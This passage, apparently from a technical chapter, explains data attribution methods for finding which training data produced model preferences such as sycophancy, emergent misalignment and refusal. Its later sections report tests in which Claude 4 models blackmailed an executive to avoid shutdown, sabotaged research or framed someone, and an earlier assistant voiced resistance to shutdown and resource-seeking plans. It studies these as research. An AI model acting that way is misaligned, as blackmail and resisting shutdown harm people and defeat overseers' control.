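Only the result for SocialIQA is clearly positive. The first MMLU result is borderline, and the second could easily be chance. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. A striking map of influence scores is therefore not enough to show that a region of the corpus matters, even when the scores come from millions of documents.

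The map also shows how typical documents in each region score, not how much the region contributed in total. Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, although the largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A rare kind of document can have a high average score and still have contributed little to the model. To estimate a region's total contribution, an investigator would need scores that hadn't been rescaled, and would have to weight their average by how often such documents appeared in training.

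The study was about abilities, but the same procedure could map a preference. The study took about 37,000 GPU-hours, and a study of preferences would need most of that compute too.

### Aiming the score at a preference

An influence function needs a behaviour with a gradient, and a label such as "neutral" from a judge model doesn't have one. The investigator has to choose a smooth substitute. The simplest is the difference between two fixed answers to the same question:

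f(θ) = log π(neutral answer | question) − log π(partisan answer | question)

The score uses the gradient for the neutral answer minus the gradient for the partisan one. If the two answers share a topic, length and vocabulary, much of what they have in common cancels out. For a question about immigration, a score based on the neutral answer alone could pick out any training text that made the model better at writing about immigration, whatever its stance. Averaging over many questions and several wordings reduces the effect of any remaining differences between the answers besides stance.

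With a reward model, the behaviour can be the difference between the scores it gives to two answers. Reward models learn from pairs in which someone has chosen the better answer, with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

where r is the reward and σ converts the difference into a probability. Min and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on 15,000 such pairs after changing some of the labels. In one experiment they switched 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they switched 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They also prepared a separate set of pairs in which the better answer was concise, or was helpful without flattering the user. The influence score estimated how far each training pair worsened the model's performance on that set.

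A switched pair scored higher than an unswitched one about 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% by chance. In the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 highest-scoring pairs for length bias to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

The clean examples effectively define the preference under investigation. As few as 50 pairs were enough, but taking them from a different dataset reduced the detection rate to 62%. An investigator studying candour would therefore want pairs that use the same kinds of prompt as the training data, in which the better answer is more candid than the other but otherwise similar to it.

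### Scores based on a model's activations

A preference such as sycophancy can appear in many different sentences, and the influence score for any one of them may reflect its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. It measures the behaviour as the dot product of v and a(x), the activity on text x, and keeps the rest of the influence formula the same.

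One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The ordinary influence function traced this answer to training examples about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Concept Influence traced it to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which are more closely related to what made the answer harmful.

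Several approximations make the method cheaper. Ignoring the Hessian and the way weights connect one text to another leaves the dot product of v and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activity. That gradient roughly reflects the difference between the activity on the training answer and the activity on the answer the model would have given itself. Using this difference directly gives

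score = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

The vector filter is an even simpler score that drops the model's own answer, leaving v · a(training answer). On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the difference score 142 seconds and the ordinary influence function 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to invert the Hessian.

The second term in the difference score represents what the model would already do. Without this term, an example can score highly for displaying a trait the model had before fine-tuning, even though the model has nothing to learn from it. Unlike the standard influence function, the difference score partly accounts for the model's starting state.

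Both shortcuts worked well when the harmful training examples resembled the harmful behaviour. They were unreliable when the training data was mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions and the behaviour was general malice, and the vector filter failed completely in some of these tests. Mistakes in arithmetic don't look malicious, so searching for examples that display a trait can miss examples that cause a model to develop it.

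Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) scores DPO training pairs by comparing two differences in the model's activity. The researchers found that during DPO, OLMo 2 7B became more willing to carry out harmful requests if they also specified a format, such as a word limit. They subtracted the model's activity on the refusal it gave before DPO from its activity on the compliant answer it gave afterwards, and averaged the result over 150 prompts. They then took the difference in activity between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, as Sun and colleagues did to predict changes in Olmo's values. A pair scored highly if its difference pointed in the same direction as the average.

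In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Once the researchers had the average difference, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge.

### When the model writes its own examples

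In RL, removing one training example can change later examples, just as the restaurant owner got no more evidence about supplier A once she stopped ordering from it. After removing an example, an investigator can keep the later data as recorded, which Rege calls replay, or let the changed learner collect new data. Rege treats the result with new data as the experience's true effect on an RL learner.

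Rege shows that the two results can even have opposite signs, using a simple learner that repeatedly chooses between two options. He also proves that replaying the recorded data cannot in general reveal the true effect, no matter how many alternative records one replays. Finding the true effect becomes possible if the learner influences later data only through choices whose probabilities are known, and if the original learner had some chance of making every relevant choice.

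RL on a language model may come close to this exception when the prompts and the reward model stay fixed, because the developer can calculate the probability of each answer. But a long answer may be so improbable under one version of the model that the recorded answers provide very little evidence about what another version would have learned.

Early methods avoided the problem by looking at one round of training at a time. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores each recorded experience by its effect on the current update to the model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution to a language model's own answers during PPO and removes unhelpful ones before the model learns from them. The filtering improved results on reasoning tasks, but the method doesn't show which answers shaped the finished model.

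Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow an experience through several rounds. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who studied political leans.) If Δ is the change in the weights caused by removing the experience, each later step updates it as

new Δ = A × old Δ + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

The first term describes how later updates carry the change forward, as in the methods that follow the training path. The second describes how the changed model would have collected different data in that round.

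Liu, Tang and colleagues tested the scores on two simulated robots by removing groups of experiences, training again for two rounds and letting the robot collect new data in the second. The scores correlated with the actual effects of removal at only 0.19 and 0.22, but TracIn's correlations were lower, at 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the second term made almost no difference, possibly because the retrained robot had only one round to collect different data. The researchers say leaving it out could matter more in other settings.

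They also used a simplified version of the method while training GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text. Filtering out the model's worst-scoring answers reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training. This shows the scores are useful for choosing data, an easier task than explaining where a finished model's preference came from.

An explanation may also have to go back through the reward model. If an assistant became sycophantic because flattery earned high rewards, scoring its answers will identify the flattering ones, but the reward model's preference for them may have come from human judgements or from the base model it was trained from. Tracing those judgements requires a second attribution, such as the one Min and colleagues carried out.

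### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the question and on which parts of the training process the investigator can use.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would this model differ without certain examples? | MAGIC | Ability to repeat the training run exactly | About one training run per behaviour |
| Did an example matter early or late in training? | TracIn or SOURCE | Checkpoints and training data | Gradients at several checkpoints |
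| Which pretraining texts support a behaviour? | TrackStar | Final weights and corpus | One gradient per document, reusable for later questions |
| Which judgements biased a reward model? | Influence function | Reward model, its training pairs and a small clean set | One compressed gradient per pair |
| Which post-training examples display a trait? | Activation-based scores | Weights, data and a direction for the trait | One or two readings of each example, without gradients |
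| Which of a model's own answers mattered during RL? | RL-IF | Recorded answers and rewards, and the weights from each round | Gradients and curvature across several rounds |

An investigator with a limited budget can score all the post-training data by activations, then apply a gradient-based method to the highest-scoring examples and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is useful because the activation scores may miss examples that teach the preference without displaying it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for several of these methods, which Matlin and colleagues used for their map.

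Lack of access to training data is often a bigger obstacle than cost. Many companies publish a model's weights but not its training data, which rules out every method in the table. Ai2, which develops Olmo, says in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that tracing an ability through a model's whole training dataset had until then happened mostly inside large laboratories. Matlin's team could do it from outside because Ai2 had released the training data and checkpoints as well as the weights.

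## Testing an attribution by changing the data and retraining

An attribution score implies a prediction about how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. If certain examples made an assistant neutral about immigration, an assistant trained without them should be less neutral, and the developer can train one to check. This test takes much more compute than scoring the examples, but it requires only a few training runs rather than one for every example.

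### Removing examples and putting them back

Suppose a developer ranks 100,000 fine-tuning examples by how much they seem to contribute to neutral answers. She removes the top 10,000, retrains from the same base model and asks the same questions. Neutral answers fall from 70% to 58%. Losing any tenth of the data might change the model, so she also retrains with 10,000 random examples removed instead, and this model is neutral 68% of the time. The test of the ranking is the 10-point difference between the two retrained models, rather than the 12-point drop from the original.

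As in a crossed design, the researcher needs several training runs on each version of the data, because a 10-point gap between two single runs could be chance. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used twelve runs for each set of removed examples, combining four initialisations with three orders of the data.

The random examples should also resemble the top-scored ones in incidental ways, such as length. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical preferences, such as preferring "themselves" to "herself" after a plural subject. For each influential sentence they removed, they removed one of the same length with similarly common words from the control's training data. They calculated the scores with one set of test sentences and measured the effect with another. Removing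 the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the construction being tested, about 2.5% of the corpus, lowered accuracy more than the control did for every preference in all five models. The median extra loss was about 12 points.

Dai and colleagues gave each retrained model the same initial weights and data order as the original. This removes much of the noise and suits questions about one particular model. Paulo and colleagues varied both, which suits questions about the effect a dataset usually has.

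The last step is to add the examples to data that doesn't produce the preference, since returning them to the original dataset only recreates the original model. In World A from the first section, either source was enough to produce neutrality, so a developer who only removed data would have thought the neutral fine-tuning answers hardly mattered. Removing them lowered neutrality only from 0.9 to 0.8, but adding them to a model with partisan pretraining raised it from 0.1 to 0.8.

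### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers who develop attribution methods want to test a whole set of scores, not just the top of the ranking. Their standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, set out as follows. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size. For each subset S, let G(S) be the sum of the attribution scores of its examples, and let F(S) be the average behaviour of models retrained on S with different seeds. Then

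LDS = rank correlation between G(S) and F(S) across the subsets

averaged over the test questions. A value of 1 means that the scores put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they were no help.

Testing groups of examples gives a clearer result than testing single examples. In the RL-IF study, Liu and colleagues found that removing one recorded experience often changed almost nothing, while results varied a lot between retraining runs. They therefore tested groups of 4,096 experiences.

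Even with groups, noise makes a method look worse than it is. If λ is the variance caused by random seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and R is the number of seeds per subset, then

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues derive this for ordinary correlations, and rank correlations shrink in much the same way. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier. A method with a noise-free correlation of 0.5 would then score only 0.24 with one seed per subset and 0.39 with five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, and such a method would score 0.42 with one seed. They also showed that researchers can estimate the noise from two seeds per subset and correct for it, which reproduced the usual five-seed result with two to five times fewer training runs.

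A high LDS doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed all the top-scored examples. Suppose 250 of 25,000 examples have very high scores. A random half of the data will contain about 125 of them, and almost never fewer than 100, so every retrained model will still have trained on many of them. If any 50 were enough to produce the preference, it could appear in all of those models but disappear if all 250 examples were removed.

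The LDS also tests only sums of individual scores, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out. With four examples, A1, A2, B1 and B2, a preference might appear only when a model trains on one A and one B. Of the six possible pairs, four produce the preference and two don't. Each example belongs to two pairs that produce it and one that doesn't, so all four deserve the same score, and the sums are identical for all six pairs. No set of individual scores could express this simple rule.

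Finally, the LDS doesn't measure how much the starting state contributes, because every retrained model begins from the same base and the correlation depends only on how the models differ. If the base model alone would be neutral 90% of the time and the choice of data moves this between 90% and 92%, a method that orders the subsets correctly gets a perfect LDS even though it explains only two percentage points of the preference.

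### Checking scores against a known source

An investigator can also start with data that is known to matter and check whether it gets high attribution scores. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this in *Under the Influence* (2026), using grammatical patterns and facts. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained other models on the same text without the sentences containing a particular pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained on the full text got right and the model trained on the filtered text got wrong, so the removed sentences were a likely source of the right answers. Then they scored a sample of the full training data and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact.

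The researchers subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the right version, to focus the scores on the property being tested. The table shows the best result from any influence method in each case, with keyword search for comparison. K-FAC is a simpler form of EK-FAC.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
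|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | up to 86% | K-FAC | Worse |
| "Anymore" and similar words after a negation | up to 51% | K-FAC | Worse |
| Word order in "which" questions | up to 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | TrackStar | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Worse |

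Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the weakest influence method throughout. Keyword search probably did so well on "himself" because the right and wrong sentences differ only in that word, so the search returned other sentences containing it.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For facts on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things a fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. Some were fragments, such as a place and a date, which probably ranked highly because the method rescales every gradient to the same length.

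A low percentage in the table therefore doesn't prove the scores wrong. The retraining tests by Dai and colleagues support this, since the sentences they removed were all of this indirect kind. For the five preferences with enough direct examples to compare, removing indirect evidence did more damage than removing the same number of sentences containing the construction.

Facts were harder to isolate than grammar. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 or 4 points, and only 261 facts in the Wikipedia model met the test for depending on those sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with a single seed, so some of the differences between methods may be noise.

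Training documents are harder to identify as the source of a fact when many of them state it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, so that the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. This was partly because the methods averaged over whole documents, although only a few words in each stated the fact. The share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points when the methods scored only the most relevant words and used log odds, so that words the model already predicted confidently still counted. A preference expressed in many training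 examples is more like a fact with 50 documents than a fact with one.

### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. Paulo and colleagues discuss one explanation, which is that the model had already learned to represent a harmful character in earlier training. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens that character because doing so makes the bad advice more probable, and the character then affects the model's answers on other topics too.

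In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The ordinary conversations alone didn't cause misalignment, so they knew the financial advice was to blame, which makes the mixture a good test for attribution. For each attribution method, they removed the 6,000 examples it selected and then retrained.

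| Method of choosing what to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC's advantage over random removal could be due to chance. With 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7, not counting variation between training runs. The activity-based method removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced the misalignment rate much more, so which risky examples are removed may matter, as well as how many.

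Reckless financial advice was easy for the judge to recognise. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B only on bad career advice, so every example was harmful. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was much less useful here, as removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

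Reading the examples is therefore a good way to separate bad advice from ordinary chat, and influence scores can help find which bad advice matters most. Paulo and colleagues found that scores calculated on one model worked better for filtering that model's own data than for filtering other models' data.

### Behaviours that filtering could not remove

Rosser and Lee's main experiment was less encouraging. They fine-tuned the mid-trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from its developers' SFT data, then studied seven behaviours that became more common: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

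They scored every example with the methods from the financial test, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusal, this seldom reduced a behaviour more than removing examples at random did. The clearest failure involved the phrase "your feelings are valid". Only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the total, combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". After they removed the top 2,500 examples, the model still used the phrase as often as before.

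A retraining test can appear to succeed because the training run failed. In one case, researchers removed the examples that a probe had linked to ethical frameworks, and the retrained model mentioned such frameworks less. But it also behaved like the mid-trained model on every other measure, so it had hardly become an assistant at all. Retraining tests should therefore measure some unrelated behaviours too.

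Changing the data directly didn't help with formatting either. Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markers from the training examples, but the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers. They counted answers with any bold text, though, so they could have missed a drop in the amount of bold text per answer.

They also trained the model on coding problems alone. It still leaned liberal and presented both sides, although code contains little about politics. It used bold formatting and called feelings valid less than it did after training on the full mixture, and its refusals didn't increase. Refusals returned when the researchers added the top-scored refusal examples to the coding problems, so refusal was the only behaviour here that passed both halves of the test.

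This fits Goodfire's finding that removing preference pairs reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 63%. Whether to comply with a harmful request is close to the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter.

### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the behaviours that survived. SFT may have taught them through faint signals spread across very many examples, so that plenty of signal remains after any tenth or quarter of the data is removed. Or the model may have already learned them in mid-training as part of an assistant character, and SFT only elicited them by making the model play that character more consistently. The second explanation is plausible because Olmo 3's mid-training data includes instruction-following examples and reasoning traces.

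Removing data can't easily distinguish the two explanations, since filtering would fail under either. A better test is to get the mid-trained model to act as an assistant without further training. Rosser and Lee did this by starting its reasoning with "Okay", a common opening. In a separate check, they counted only the answers that were usable as an assistant's reply. If a behaviour then appears as often as it does after SFT, SFT did not have to teach it. For some behaviours, this eliminated the whole difference between the mid-trained and SFT models.

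In another test, the researchers took a response in which the developers' own SFT model showed a behaviour, cut the response off just before the behaviour began, and had both models continue it. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours.

Training on a narrow, unrelated dataset is useful evidence too, but less decisive. Coding answers written by another model might carry faint traces of its politics, as in subliminal learning. Combining the tests gives a more convincing picture:

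| Behaviour | Filtering beats random removal | After coding problems only | Mid-trained model acting as an assistant | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | No increase | Still refuses less | Taught by identifiable examples |
| Valid feelings | No | Weaker | Gap remains | Taught, perhaps by many examples |
| Bold formatting | No | Weaker | Gap remains | Unclear |
| Liberal lean, both sides | No | Appears | Little or no gap | Elicited |

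Rosser and Lee also repeated the experiment from the pretrained checkpoint, training for four times as long. If mid-training created the assistant character, a model that skipped it should have more to learn from SFT, and filtering should work better. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for the "valid feelings" behaviour, and training on narrow data produced less of the assistant's usual behaviour than it had in the mid-trained model. Both differences suggest that SFT elicits a character learned in mid-training, though the pretrained model still acquired most of the behaviours.

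What counts as elicited, like what counts as seed, depends on the starting point. A study that started before mid-training might find that the model learned its liberal lean during mid-training.

The experiment was a small version of real training. Rosser and Lee used a 1% sample of the SFT data and trained only a rank-64 adapter, a small set of added weights. Their model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version the developers released. A short run may bring out existing habits without teaching many new ones, so filtering could remove more behaviours in full training.

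### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Changing what an example teaches may have a large effect even when removing the example has little. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models admit that some questions, such as when AI will take over the world, have no reliable answer. The researchers used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT data, then either deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the answers but kept the questions.

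Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to admit ignorance made all four models admit ignorance more often, and rewriting them to be confident had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

They repeated the experiment with refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal left the score at 0.83, but rewriting the answers in those examples to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.63, which suggests that much of the effect came from the new answers rather than from the choice of examples. On another test, random rewriting did about as much damage as targeted rewriting. Making the model refuse more also made it turn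 down more harmless requests.

Rewriting a training example is a good way to change a preference, but it is weak evidence about where the preference came from, because the new answer is itself new training data. If a developer replaces a recipe with a refusal and the model then refuses more, this shows that the model can learn to refuse from the new example, not that the recipe had been making it comply. Deleting the example is a closer test of its original role, and here deletion had very little effect.

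### Why some example always ranks first

Some example will always score highest, whatever caused the behaviour. Suppose an investigator scores 25,000 examples and every score is normally distributed random noise. The highest score will typically be about four standard deviations above the average, which looks impressive. When she reads that example, she already knows which preference she wants to explain, so she may well find a phrase that seems to explain it.

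Even when some examples affect a model more than others, its behavior may not have a single cause. Paulo and colleagues sorted their examples of bad career advice into ten equal groups by influence score and trained a model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, the most influential group raised misalignment by about 20 points and the least influential group lowered it by about 20, so the scores were informative. Yet training on a random 5% of the advice, about 300 examples, made a model at least as misaligned as training on the whole dataset did. No single example was therefore necessary, including the top-ranked one.

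To test whether a few examples account for most of a preference, an investigator can remove increasing amounts of data in order of score and plot the results beside those of random removal. If a few examples matter most, the curve for removal by score should drop early. When Rosser and Lee tried this with the preference for presenting both sides, using the judge's scores, the two curves fell together. An investigator who gets such a plot should report that the method found no concentrated source, instead of listing the top ten examples.

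### When attribution methods disagree

Different attribution methods often choose different training examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, text similarity as measured by a separate model, and shared words. They used one method's scores to predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were from the same family. Between families, it rose above 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text similarity.

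The disagreement was much the same across models, so it isn't just noise. The families of methods measure different things. A method based on shared words finds examples that look like the behaviour, while a gradient method finds examples that push the weights towards it. Neither ranking by itself shows which examples the preference depended on.

Methods in one family can also be wrong for the same reason. Path-based scores can have large errors even after the correction for AdamW. When Deng and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama 3.2 1B twelvefold, the corrected scores' correlation with the true effects fell from 0.67 to 0.28. Most of the remaining error came from treating each change in the weights as if it had a proportional effect on later steps. Deng and colleagues also developed a way to use the original run to estimate the size of this error for each example, without retraining.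 In their tests, the estimates had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an investigator could use them to discard the least reliable scores.

Someone with a dozen methods available can choose the one that supports the claim they want to make. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could do this even after other methods had given negative results. A company that wanted to blame a model's political lean on a supplier's dataset could try several methods and publish only the ranking with that dataset at the top. An honest investigator can end up doing the same by trying methods until one gives a list that looks sensible.

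The best protection against being misled by chance is to choose the method, the number of examples to remove and the test questions before seeing any scores, then publish the retraining result whatever it is. An investigator who tries several methods should test each by retraining, compare it with random removal, and report how many methods were tried. With twelve useless methods and a 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one appears to work could be as high as 46%.

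## Finding the source of an unwanted preference: four investigations

When a model turns out to have an unwanted preference, its developer has to remove it and would also like to know where it came from. The two tasks need different evidence. Anthropic attempted both when its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. OpenAI did so twice, first when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and later when its models kept mentioning goblins. In the fourth investigation, researchers had planted the unwanted objective themselves, so they could check whether investigators found the right answer.

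### Blackmail in a fictional office

In the best-known test, an AI that can read a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's short public account, *Teaching Claude why*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives similar rates for other companies' models, with 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for GPT-4.1. A mistake unique to Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the companies could have made similar mistakes, and their models probably learned from much of the same internet text.

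Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or a lack of safety examples involving tools might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on its pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible.

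If the safety training had taught Claude to blackmail, more of that training should have made the problem worse. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of it on a smaller model, and the misbehaviour fell slightly before levelling off. In a related experiment, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small model and gave each the same RL. The baseline version improved, and the versions that had started out better kept their lead. This is good evidence against the first explanation but much weaker evidence about the second, because the RL used only tasks designed to make the model harmless and would not have revealed, for example, a side effect of learning to code.

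The misbehaviour also appeared before any RL. A model that had only been through pretraining and some general chat training blackmailed more than 60% of the time. The chat examples came from one of Anthropic's production RL runs and could have passed on some of that model's dispositions, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Even so, the result is hard to explain if RL was the main cause.

Another clue came from changing the AI's name. In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training had improved the Claude character in particular, and that under another name the model drew on its expectations of AIs in general. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, and they report this comparison only for sabotage,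 not for blackmail.

The most direct test of the gap was to change the training tasks. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat tasks with harmful requests, leaving the requests unchanged. A model trained on these tasks never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the misbehaviour tests than a model trained on the plain chat tasks alone. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the experiment doesn't show whether the tools or the new instructions mattered more.

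### Why a remedy doesn't identify the cause

Much of the investigation was a search for training that would stop the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, one each for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model declined a similar temptation lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size of that larger set worked equally well, even though its examples had users facing the dilemmas and the model only advising them.

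In other experiments, the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it general chat training. With a large set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

These remedies are impressive, but they would probably have worked whatever the cause. Glasses correct poor eyesight whether it came from genes or from years of close reading. Suppose a gap in safety training and a faulty reward seem equally likely causes at first. If better examples had a 90% chance of working against a training gap and an 80% chance against a faulty reward, their success raises the probability of a gap only from 50% to 53%.

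Kutasov and colleagues treat the success of the stories as evidence that the misbehaviour came from pretraining, because the stories resemble pretraining text and change how the model expects AIs to behave. The argument is reasonable, but it has the same weakness as rewriting training examples, since the stories are also new training data. In their first story experiment, the comparison model was trained without the extra documents. Training another model on equally long stories about kind people, or with no particular theme, would have shown whether the behaviour of the fictional AIs mattered. The researchers say they are still unsure what such stories need to contain.

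A remedy can also work on a test while leaving the cause in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

Even if the gap explanation is right, the blackmail had two sources, dispositions from pretraining and the lack of safety examples involving tools. Changing either might have prevented it, as in World B from the first section, where removing one source was enough to remove the preference. Data attribution would also fail to identify the second source, because an influence function can rank only the examples a model trained on.

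### The case for blaming science fiction

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic named a broader source. It believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The Next Web wrote in its introduction that Anthropic "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction, but later in the article doubted that the explanation was complete.

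The idea fits the evidence but is still a conjecture, so "tracing" is too strong a word for it. Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports scoring the pretraining documents or training a model without the stories.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) comes closest to tracing a preference to its source, though in an older model. Roger Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC method to estimate which training passages most influenced an early Anthropic assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For their 52-billion-parameter model, these were largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, which often wanted to preserve themselves. When the assistant described a plan to seize resources, the most influential passages were almost all articles about the dangers of AI, so serious warnings may matter as well as fiction.

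That assistant was talking about shutdown, not blackmailing anyone. The researchers also didn't retrain it without the passages. They point out that if the behaviour had come from a general ability to plan, the influence might be spread over so many training examples that none would rank near the top. A list of the highest-scoring passages therefore favours explanations based on imitation.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four smaller models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models to choose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in thousands of situations. They had written extra training documents for some topics but not others.

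| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, topics with extra documents | Misaligned choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices, so what models read about AI can affect how they act. But a remedy can reduce a problem by more than its suspected cause contributed. On the first set of topics in the table, adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, while removing the existing text lowered it by only 14. Someone who knew only about the 36-point drop could easily have blamed bad stories for most of the problem.

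The filter removed factual discussion of AI as well as fiction, so the 14 points don't measure the effect of science fiction alone. The remaining 31% is also hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random between two actions would score 50%.

After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs was, surprisingly, less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. If so, removing evil robots from Claude's pretraining text might not have reduced the blackmail. But they trained only one model of each kind, and these models were far too small to carry out the blackmail test.

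To test the conjecture on Claude, Anthropic could replace the stories about hostile AIs in its pretraining text with other fiction, repeat the Claude 4 post-training and run the blackmail test again. It would also need a control model with the same amount of unrelated fiction replaced. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, but Anthropic could start with a smaller one that shows the same behaviour.

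### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

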